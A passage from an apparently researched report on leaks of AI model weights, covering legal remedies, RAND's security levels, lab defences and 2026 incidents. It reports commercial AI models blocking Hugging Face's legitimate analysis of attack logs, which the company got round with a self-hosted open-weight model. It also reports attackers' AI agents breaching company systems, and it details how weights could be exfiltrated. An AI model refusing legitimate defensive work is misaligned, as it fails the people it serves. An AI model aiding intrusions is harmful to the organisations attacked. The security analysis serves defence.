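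*s* is likely to be small, because most businesses that pay for AI have lawyers, and few would knowingly build their products on a stolen model. They also pay for reliable servers and regular updates, which the leaked file doesn't provide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Several of them have strong models, including open-weight ones, so a good model is evidently not enough to win most of the market. This is weaker evidence about a stolen copy of the best model, which those companies did not have.

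### Meta gained from openness, but it did not sell LLaMA

The best argument that leaks cost little is Meta's experience. The leaked Google memo of 2023, "We Have No Moat", described Meta as the clear winner from the LLaMA leak. Its author, a Google researcher, reasoned that outsiders were improving Meta's model for free and that Meta could use their work in its own products. He also expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good.

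Much of this was right. Meta would otherwise have had to pay for the hobbyists' and universities' work on LLaMA, or do without it. It was still releasing open-weight models in 2026, which it would hardly have done if having its weights in public had hurt it badly. The whole LLaMA project used $12 million to $15 million of computing, a small investment for a company of Meta's size.

But Meta earned its money from advertising and had no LLaMA sales to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their closed models, and a leak would let other people offer the same product. The two companies' combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

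That growth also counts against the memo's prediction about customers. People have paid enormous sums for the best closed models even though free ones have been only months behind. Some presumably pay to have the best model available, which a leaked copy would give them. Others pay for convenience and support, and would keep paying after a leak. The revenue figures don't separate the two groups, so they can't show how much a leak would cost.

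A closed developer would also find it hard to get the kind of free help Meta received. Programmers published their work on LLaMA under their own names, and many had good reason to think Meta would tolerate it. People who improved a stolen copy of a closed model would have to hide their work, so its owner might never see the results.

The miqu leak is a closer comparison, because Mistral was selling a model of similar quality. Mistral's mild response suggests that the damage was bearable, but the leaked model was an old one. No laboratory is known to have lost the complete weights of its best current model, so there is no record of how much the most expensive kind of leak would cost.

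## What the law protects once weights are out

A company whose weights leak can try to recover its losses in court, and the type of claim determines whom it can sue. Trade-secret law suits weights best, but its protection can end once enough copies are public. Copyright would survive a leak, though it may not cover weights. A contract gives the owner rights only against the people who agreed to it.

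Many other lawsuits concern whether developers infringe authors' copyright by training on their work. Their outcomes won't settle whether a developer has rights in its own weights.

### What makes weights a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which Elon Musk's AI company filed against a former engineer, sets out the main tests. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must be valuable because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The defendant must also have acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, for example through theft, misrepresentation or breaking a duty of secrecy.

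Someone who played no part in the theft can also be liable if they acquire a trade secret while knowing, or having "reason to know", that somebody else obtained it improperly. This matters for leaked weights because most people who hold a copy will have got it second-hand.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) defines a trade secret in nearly the same way. It also covers people who ought to have known about the theft, and it extends to "infringing goods", which are products that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A chatbot that runs on stolen weights would arguably count, although the word "goods" doesn't fit an online service well.

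A closed model's weights easily pass the value test for trade secrets. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a post from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the American criteria. A defendant is more likely to argue that the owner did too little to keep the weights secret.

xAI described its own in some detail. It checked the backgrounds of people who might see its data, trained them to handle it, encrypted their devices and followed a US government security standard. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement, and leavers certified that they had returned everything. In a later complaint against OpenAI, xAI added that it monitored unusual downloads and let only a small group see the code of Grok, its language model, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

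These precautions did not prevent the alleged theft, but the law requires only that precautions be reasonable.

The two best-documented leaks would have been difficult trade-secret cases. Meta had published LLaMA's architecture and training methods and sent the weights to outside researchers, so it would have had to rely on its screening of applicants and its licence. Arthur Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed miqu "quite openly" would have greatly helped any defendant. A company can share a trade secret without losing protection if every recipient has promised to keep it secret. Mistral's customers may have done so, but their contracts are not public.

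### When a public copy ends the secret

Neither the American statute nor the Directive sets a number of downloads or days online after which information stops being secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court considered a DVD-decryption program that had spread across the internet. The court accepted that a brief or obscure posting need not destroy a secret. But the owners had no evidence that the secret still existed when the defendant posted it, and the court reversed an order against publication.

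By that reasoning, a model that spends an hour on Hugging Face before its owner has it removed might remain a secret, especially if the site logged few complete downloads. LLaMA almost certainly would not, since hobbyists had it running on a phone ten days after the torrent appeared.

An owner could reply that nobody "knows" 65 billion numbers, and that reading a stolen file is not a proper way to learn them. No ruling on that argument has turned up.

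The leaker remains liable even if the weights are no longer secret, because the disclosure was unlawful when it happened. Under the American Act, the owner can claim either a reasonable royalty or its actual loss plus any gain to the wrongdoer that the loss does not already cover. The loss is roughly the revenue the owner loses, and the gain is roughly the development cost a rival saves. However, an individual leaker could hardly pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

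### What Linwei Ding took

The two closest American cases involve engineers at leading AI companies. In neither do the published accounts of what was missing mention weights.

Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that, according to the prosecution, he copied internal documents into Apple's Notes app and then saved them as PDFs.

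The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but nothing listed was a trained model. The files would have helped someone build a system for training models, and in 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to build one.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were trying to turn Google's workplace rules into criminal law. The jury had to mark which documents it considered secrets. In January 2026 it convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

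Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, but the theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that there was "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

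On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports an additional fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

The sentence was light, given that each count of theft carries up to ten years. Beck Reed Riden mentions a chemist who received 14 years in 2022 for stealing coating formulas, after a jury convicted her of economic espionage as well as conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but a thief's sentence may depend heavily on whether prosecutors can prove a link to a foreign government.

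To convict someone of ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the person intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically and knew the owner would be harmed. An employee who put weights online for free might deny intending any economic benefit, but that argument would be hard to win because a free copy saves other people money.

### What Xuechen Li took

xAI accuses Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of copying files from his work laptop to private storage on 25 July 2025. On the same day he received the money from the second of two share sales, which together brought him about $7 million. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted his system logs, then admitted this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present.

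The complaint lists model weights among the trade secrets xAI protects, but its account of what Li took refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" related to Grok and does not mention weights. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports the accusation that he stole xAI's "entire code base". The code would reveal a lot about how xAI builds its models, but a company would not normally keep trained weights with it.

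xAI noticed the copying on 11 August during a routine check of its security logs, and sued on 28 August. Five days later it obtained the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that investigators could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or even discuss the subject with their staff. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

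An order like this can contain a leak while the files are still on a few devices belonging to a known person. This one came 39 days after the copying and 22 days after xAI discovered it, partly because xAI first tried to negotiate. The same delay would have been far too long to contain the LLaMA leak.

FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him. He then invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could do so question by question. We found no report of a final judgment or criminal charges against Li.

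xAI also sued OpenAI, without success so far. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the case because xAI had described what its employees did before they left but nothing that OpenAI itself had done. She gave xAI permission to try again, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports a second defeat on 15 June. The restraining order had weakened this claim. Because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that he had used its files there.

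### Proving that a rival used stolen material

Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to show that stolen code affected a rival's model. Beck Reed Riden considers this unusually difficult to prove, since even the people who build these systems do not fully understand how they work.

In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company overcame a similar problem with circumstantial evidence. Its expert testified that a rival could not have independently developed the driving abilities it demonstrated only ten weeks after WeRide's former hardware chief left. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual position on the roof as WeRide did. The court found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction.

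Development speed is a less useful clue in AI, where many companies release better models every few months. But an owner of stolen weights may have better evidence than an owner of stolen code, because a fingerprint can link one model to another. If the suspect model is closed, the owner would need a court to order access to it. Courts usually order this only after a case has survived the stage where xAI's case failed.

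### Does copyright cover weights?

If copyright covered weights, it would help an owner more after a leak because it does not depend on secrecy. Anyone who copied a leaked file without permission could infringe it, even without knowing where the file came from.

American lawyers tend to doubt that copyright protects weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) considers weights unlikely to qualify because they come from training rather than human authorship. It also considers them unlikely to be patentable, since bare numbers do not fit any category in patent law.

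The cost of training does not change this. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused copyright protection to the listings in an ordinary telephone directory because copyright rewards originality, and hard work alone is not enough.

A developer could still argue that its engineers are the authors because they choose the data, design the architecture and adjust the training until the model behaves as they want. American law also defines a computer program broadly, as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result, and weights arguably fit that description. The developer could also point to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a machine produces the final file.

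Weights differ from compiled code, though, because training does not translate anything the engineers wrote. A compiled file still contains the programmer's expression, since the compiler translated the programmer's own instructions. The engineers who train a model could not have predicted the value of a single weight, and most of the expression that influenced the weights belongs to the people who wrote the training text. The case against copyright in the weights therefore seems stronger than the case for it, at least in the United States.

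No court ruling or official statement appears to settle whether copyright protects model weights. The closest authorities concern what AI systems produce. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not generally make someone the author of the result. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. A developer would name its engineers as authors, so neither decision rules out copyright in weights.

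The answer may be different in other countries. Britain's copyright law of 1988 protects some works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work as its author. That could help a developer if a court accepted weights as a literary work.

The EU has a separate right for databases that required a large investment, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* considers whether it might cover weights. A database must be a collection of independent items that a user can access individually, which is an obstacle because a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's top court has also excluded investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting existing data, and a developer's main investment is in creating the weights.

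The rest of a leaked package is easier to protect than the weights. Chambers thinks copyright may cover a model's code, configuration files and documentation, so someone who posts these with the weights may infringe copyright even if it doesn't cover the weights themselves. A careful leaker could leave these files out.

### Meta's takedown notices and Mistral's restraint

Meta relied on copyright when it tried to remove LLaMA from public sites in March 2023. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. The notice described Meta as the copyright owner "and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA, and the alleged wrong as "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use".

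Meta's notice was broadly worded. Meta identified the protected material only as LLaMA, linked to its announcement, and did not explain why copyright would apply to weights. It also accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads. If llama-dl contained only a way to fetch the files, Meta's claim depended on two doubtful assumptions, that copyright covers the weights and that helping people find them infringes that copyright.

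GitHub did not have to decide either point. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a hosting site avoids liability for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. The person who posted the material can object, and the site can then restore it unless the claimant sues. GitHub applied Meta's notice to every copy of llama-dl on its site after Meta's contractor reviewed a "representative number" of them and alleged that most infringed too. GitHub says that publishing a notice implies no view of its merits, so the removals are not evidence that Meta was right.

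Hugging Face received a similar notice about a page running LLaMA. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero wrote on the company's behalf that it was investigating and wanted Meta and the page's owner to discuss the claim in public. A later commenter complained that the link to the discussion was dead, and the outcome is unclear.

A DMCA takedown is a cheap way to remove leaked weights and the owner's fastest remedy, but it applies only to copyright, which is the owner's most doubtful right. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* warns that a claimant can owe damages for knowingly making a false claim of infringement. While the law remains unsettled, however, a developer can honestly believe that copyright protects its weights.

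Mistral, by contrast, did not ask for miqu's removal. This may have won it some goodwill with programmers, but publicly tolerating the copies would have made a later trade-secret claim very difficult. Mistral could still have pursued any contract claim it had against the customer.

Mistral was also in a weak position to claim copyright in miqu. It had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so if weights count as authored work, much of that work was Meta's.

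### Whom a licence binds

Contract law gives the owner a stronger claim, but only against someone who agreed to a contract. Li signed a confidentiality agreement on his first day at xAI, and the researchers Meta approved for LLaMA accepted its licence. If they broke those terms, the companies could sue them without proving that anyone owned the weights.

Someone who downloads leaked weights from 4chan has not signed a contract with the developer, so developers try to bind such people through the wording of the licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), for example, sets terms for "use, reproduction, distribution and modification" and treats using the model as acceptance. But American courts generally want evidence that people had notice of the terms before holding them to a contract. A licence file in the download may provide that notice, which is missing if someone renames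 the model and shares it without the licence.

Open-source software licences can be enforced against strangers because they rest on copyright. Nobody may copy the software without permission, and the licence grants permission on certain conditions, so anyone who copies it and ignores the conditions infringes, even if they never agreed to the licence. If copyright does not cover weights, a downloader needs no permission, and the licence does not bind someone who never agreed to it.

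*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) shows how a licence could protect weights even if copyright does not. A federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM telephone directory against a buyer, although copyright did not protect the listings. But the court also observed that the licence would not affect somebody who found a copy in the street. A person who downloads leaked weights is in much the same position.

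In some courts, a contract claim might fail even against a buyer who clicked "I accept". In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that copyright law overrode a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics. Courts have had little chance to consider these arguments for models, because developers have suspended accounts for breaking their terms but have rarely, if ever, sought damages or an injunction.

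### One leak, four people

Suppose a developer gives a business customer a copy of a closed model under a confidentiality agreement. An employee of the customer sells a copy on a forum to a buyer who knows where it came from. The employee then uploads the file to a public hosting site under another name. A stranger trains it further and publishes the derivative model under a free licence, and a start-up builds a product on the derivative without knowing its history.

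| Person | Trade secret | Copyright, if it covers weights | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaker | Liable, and may face prosecution | Infringes by copying and publishing | Probably broke the employer's rules; the developer can sue the customer |
| The hosting site | Probably safe from a federal civil claim in the US | Safe if it removes the file promptly after notice | No relevant promise to the developer |
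| The forum buyer | Liable for knowingly acquiring the file | Infringes by copying | None with the developer |
| The start-up | Liable only once it has reason to know, and only if a secret remains | Infringes even without knowing | None with the developer |

The leaker is the easiest to sue but probably has the least money, so the developer would do better to claim against the customer, which promised to keep the file secret and may have insurance.

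In the US, a site hosting leaked weights could ignore a letter about stolen secrets with less risk than a letter about copyright. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from claims over what their users post. It makes an exception for intellectual property, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act, by its own terms, does not count as an intellectual-property law for this purpose. In the EU, the Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, so a site that learns it is hosting a stolen secret must act to keep its legal protection.

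The forum buyer can be liable even if the file never left a hard drive. California courts have held that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation, but acquiring one while knowing it was stolen is. Federal criminal law also covers people who knowingly buy stolen secrets. If the buyer paid before the file became public, the later upload does not undo the offence. The developer would struggle, however, to find a buyer who used a false name and paid in cryptocurrency.

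The developer would first send the start-up a letter explaining where the model came from, supported by a fingerprint test. From then on, the start-up would have reason to know the model's origin, and continuing to use the weights could be misappropriation. A judge might decide that the start-up should have been suspicious earlier, for instance if an anonymous account had posted a model nearly as good as a famous paid one. In exceptional cases, an American court can let a defendant keep using the weights if it pays a royalty. The EU Directive has a similar rule for defendants who acted innocently at first, if stopping them would cause disproportionate harm.

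If the file has been spreading for six months, the weights are probably no longer a trade secret, and the letter may have no legal force. Copyright would then be the developer's only real claim against the start-up, and that claim would depend on the unsettled question of authorship. The free licence would not protect the start-up from such a claim, because the stranger who granted it had no rights in the original weights.

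The start-up's customers face little legal risk. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California court considered a company that had run software allegedly built with stolen source code but had never had the code. The court compared the company to someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe. People who send questions to the start-up's chatbot are in the same position, because they never receive the weights.

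## How laboratories guard their weights

Courts can punish a leak but can seldom undo it, so a laboratory's best protection is to prevent leaks. Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. For each class, it described a security level that would probably stop those attackers.

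| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Passwords plus a second check, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
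| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, some of which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from outside networks except when serving customers, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of all the lower ones. The extra layers matter because an attacker has to get through every one. If the chance of breaking a single layer is *q*, the chance of breaking *k* independent layers is:

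*q*ᵏ

If *q* is one half, the attacker succeeds 25 per cent of the time against two layers, 6 per cent against four and 0.4 per cent against eight. Eight layers give little more protection than one if they share a weakness, such as a single administrator with access to all of them.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and RAND's experts agreed only about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company's statement that it meets SL3 is therefore much weaker evidence of security than a successful test against real attackers.

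The miqu leak, in which a customer's employee uploaded Mistral's model, could have happened at a lab that met SL2, because that level does not cover insiders. Better security on Mistral's own computers would not have prevented the leak, since customers already had the file. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system.

RAND has since applied the same approach to research secrets, the methods that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 kinds of attack and defines five levels of protection. These methods are harder to guard than weights because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give them away. The main defence is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers'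 travel and remote work.

Others now use the 2024 levels as a common reference. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, assumed that most of the audience had read RAND's report. The speaker also said that developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Any laboratory that does this with a closed model falls short of SL2.

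### Fewer people and fewer copies

Most employees who work with a model need only its answers. At SL3, a company therefore keeps the weights on dedicated machines and gives staff a software interface that lets them run the model but makes copying the weights difficult. This protects against dishonest employees and intruders who have taken over an employee's account.

If each person with access to the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 20 lowers the overall risk from 63 per cent to 2 per cent. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a limit in the low tens. Others considered that unnecessary or unworkable, presumably because researchers who want to alter a model or find a fault in it may need more access than the interface allows.

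Requiring a second person's approval protects the weights from someone who still has access to them. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists the controls the company was planning or already using. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible.

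With this rule, one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to steal the weights. The rule fails if two people work together, or if the approver gets so many requests that they stop reading them. It also slows urgent repairs, because an engineer fixing a fault at night has to wake someone for approval.

Anthropic's list also includes fake model weights. Employees have no reason to open a decoy, so an attempt to open one is a strong sign of an intruder. Decoys cost very little, but they raise the alarm only after someone is already inside.

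### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are enormous compared with the text it produces. A company can therefore restrict how much data leaves its servers and still answer customers. The time a thief needs to send out a file is:

file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

At 1 megabit per second, sending a 130 GB file takes about 12 days, compared with 17 minutes on the gigabit office connection described earlier. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3, at 1.4 TB, would take about 130 days. Compressing the weights further before sending them would shorten these times.

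RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

At about four bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabit per second lets through about 31,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for many servers. But if a company applies the limit separately to each of 1,000 servers, together they can send a gigabit per second, and stealing the weights takes 17 minutes instead of 12 days, so the limit has to cover the whole site. Developers also need to move complete models between data centres, and every exception for a legitimate transfer is a possible route for theft.

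At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on transfer speed, because an intruder who controls a server can change its software settings. Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody notices it before it finishes. xAI discovered Xuechen Li's alleged copying of its files 17 days afterwards, in a routine check of its logs. A thief limited to 1 megabit per second could send 130 GB in about 12 days.

### Encryption while the model runs

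Laboratories can easily encrypt weights in storage and while moving them between machines. Protecting them during use is harder, because processors need the unencrypted numbers for their calculations. Confidential computing uses special hardware to decrypt the weights only inside a protected area, which the owner of the building and the operator of the cloud service cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in 2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production.

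Hardware encryption still leaves gaps in the protection of weights, according to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). The hardware encrypts data travelling to the AI processor but leaves the weights unencrypted in the processor's own memory, where it relies only on access controls. Someone with physical access to the chip might get around those controls. The protection also covers only a group of compatible machines, at most a full rack, so one incompatible machine in a larger system breaks it.

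Confidential computing also slows models down by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and most models run without it. If Anthropic had needed 10 to 20 per cent more processors to compensate in 2025, its estimated $2.7 billion bill for serving customers would have risen by between $270 million and $540 million. This is a rough upper estimate, since slower answers do not always require more processors. The increase would be comparable to the cost of a large training run, which helps explain why developers hesitate to use confidential computing.

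CloakLM is a cheaper, software-only defence against someone who copies a processor's memory from outside the server. Ordinary software stores weights in long, unbroken stretches and a predictable order, so a thief may be able to reassemble them. CloakLM scatters them across the memory and can reshuffle them periodically. It also fills the connection to the processor with harmless traffic, which leaves a thief less capacity for copying data.

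| Measurement | Ordinary software | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight memory in unbroken stretches | Over 90% | Under 3% |
| Reassembling a model from copied memory | Up to 11 GB in about eight hours | Failed even for 64 MB in the same time |
| Time to copy 48 GB | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Extra time to load a model | None | 9.1 seconds (8 billion parameters) to 35.5 seconds (30 billion) |

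Jain and colleagues put the extra loading time at about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. They found no measurable delay in the model's answers once it was running, as long as the software did not reshuffle the weights too often.

The results are promising for a measure that takes so few resources, but the tests were fairly easy. A thief who has copied the memory can work on it for much longer than eight hours and may find a better way to reassemble it than the one the researchers tried. They tested only models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and they simulated one of the two attacks because they lacked the equipment for it. Eight minutes also gives a security team very little time to respond.

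CloakLM depends on the server's software being trustworthy, so it does not protect against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the server. It would not have prevented the LLaMA or miqu leaks, in which people passed on files they already had. It is best suited to rented machines, where the developer controls the software but not the building.

### Isolation and special hardware

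The most capable states may know about flaws in ordinary software years before the public does. For SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore calls for putting the most important controls in hardware and physically separating the weights from other systems. It recommends developing a device, similar to the sealed modules banks use for encryption keys, that would keep the weights inside and release only the model's answers.

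These measures interfere with ordinary work. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault in a commercial service. Guards would supervise everyone who entered, and the company would buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or make its own. RAND expects some of the changes to take years.

Anthropic has tried to find out how much productivity it would lose by using isolated networks. In May 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap said the company doubted such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security restrictions and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This was faster progress than it had expected, but it had done little work on the physical security to match, and the update gives no figure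 for the lost productivity.

Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a server's answers came from a particular set of weights. The check could help expose tampering or other data disguised as a model's answers. While developing the prototype, the company began adding digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless error.

### What the companies have promised

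Anthropic's written commitments have changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. That version, released in May, also narrowed ASL-3, the standard for protecting weights, by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

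Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first put ASL-3 into effect that same month, with Claude Opus 4. The change therefore lowered the requirement just as it began to apply.

Anthropic argued that people seeking help with a chemical or biological attack were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal them. This may be right about the risk of attacks, but it is a poor basis for deciding how to protect intellectual property. The Google and xAI cases both involved engineers accused of taking files they could reach through their jobs, and a single such employee with access to the weights could take a model.

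In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now only an industry recommendation, for models that could design new chemical or biological weapons or automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

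The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That concern is reasonable for AI risk in general but less convincing for theft, because a laboratory's security protects its own weights whatever its rivals do. But strong security takes money and researchers' time, so a company that adopts it when its rivals don't could still fall behind.

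The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since it promises a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the catastrophic risk is contained. But that promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it may rarely apply.

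A more practical problem is that Anthropic may need stronger security before its planned improvements are due. The company considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, and its own recommendations would then call for something like SL4. Its main security goal, to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, has a target date of 1 July 2027. The Roadmap describes its targets as public goals rather than firm commitments.

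OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capabilities, and during development as well for "Critical" capabilities. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement all trigger security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ones.

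In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, gives more detail about weights. For unreleased models, it lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. Most of these measures belong to RAND's first two levels, and the approval rule belongs to SL3. The list does not show which level OpenAI meets, because the company says it is incomplete.

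Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale more directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry.

Meta's framework of February 2025 is much vaguer. It limits a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts, with protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practical. The last condition lets Meta decide that a defence costs too much. Both companies have released stronger models since then and may have revised these rules.

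### Four incidents in 2026

The group that reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos in April could use the model, but there are no reports that it obtained the weights. RAND's security levels would not have helped much, because they cover theft of the weights but not misuse of the service that gives customers access to a model.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face went deeper into the company's own systems. Over a weekend, the attackers' AI agents reached several groups of internal servers, and Hugging Face later analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The company said its published software was clean, but files can be copied without being altered, so this does not settle whether the intruders took any of the private models that customers store there.

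Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. It then changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which is the kind of speed needed for limits on outgoing data to work.

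In September the security company Hacktron gained access to OpenAI code. OpenAI is not known to have made any statement about weights in that case. As with the theft of Mistral's code in May, access to code does not by itself mean access to a trained model.

In October researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

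If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its models held. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the weights are well defended, because nothing in the published account indicates that Cathedral's agents tried to reach them. The only confirmed intrusion of 2026 to reach unpublished weights was at Fireworks AI.

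## How governments have responded

In June 2023, two American senators sent Meta a letter in response to a leak, the only one of the main government measures on model weights that was openly a reaction to one. The rules that followed deal mostly with catastrophic harm, and in 2026 American officials turned to distillation, which does not involve taking the weights.

### The senators' letter to Meta

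On 6 June 2023, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how LLaMA had leaked. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known" the model would spread, given how few protections it had.

The senators gave Meta nine days to answer. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what technical safeguards it had used. They also asked for any takedown notices it had sent, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an API or on machines Meta controlled.

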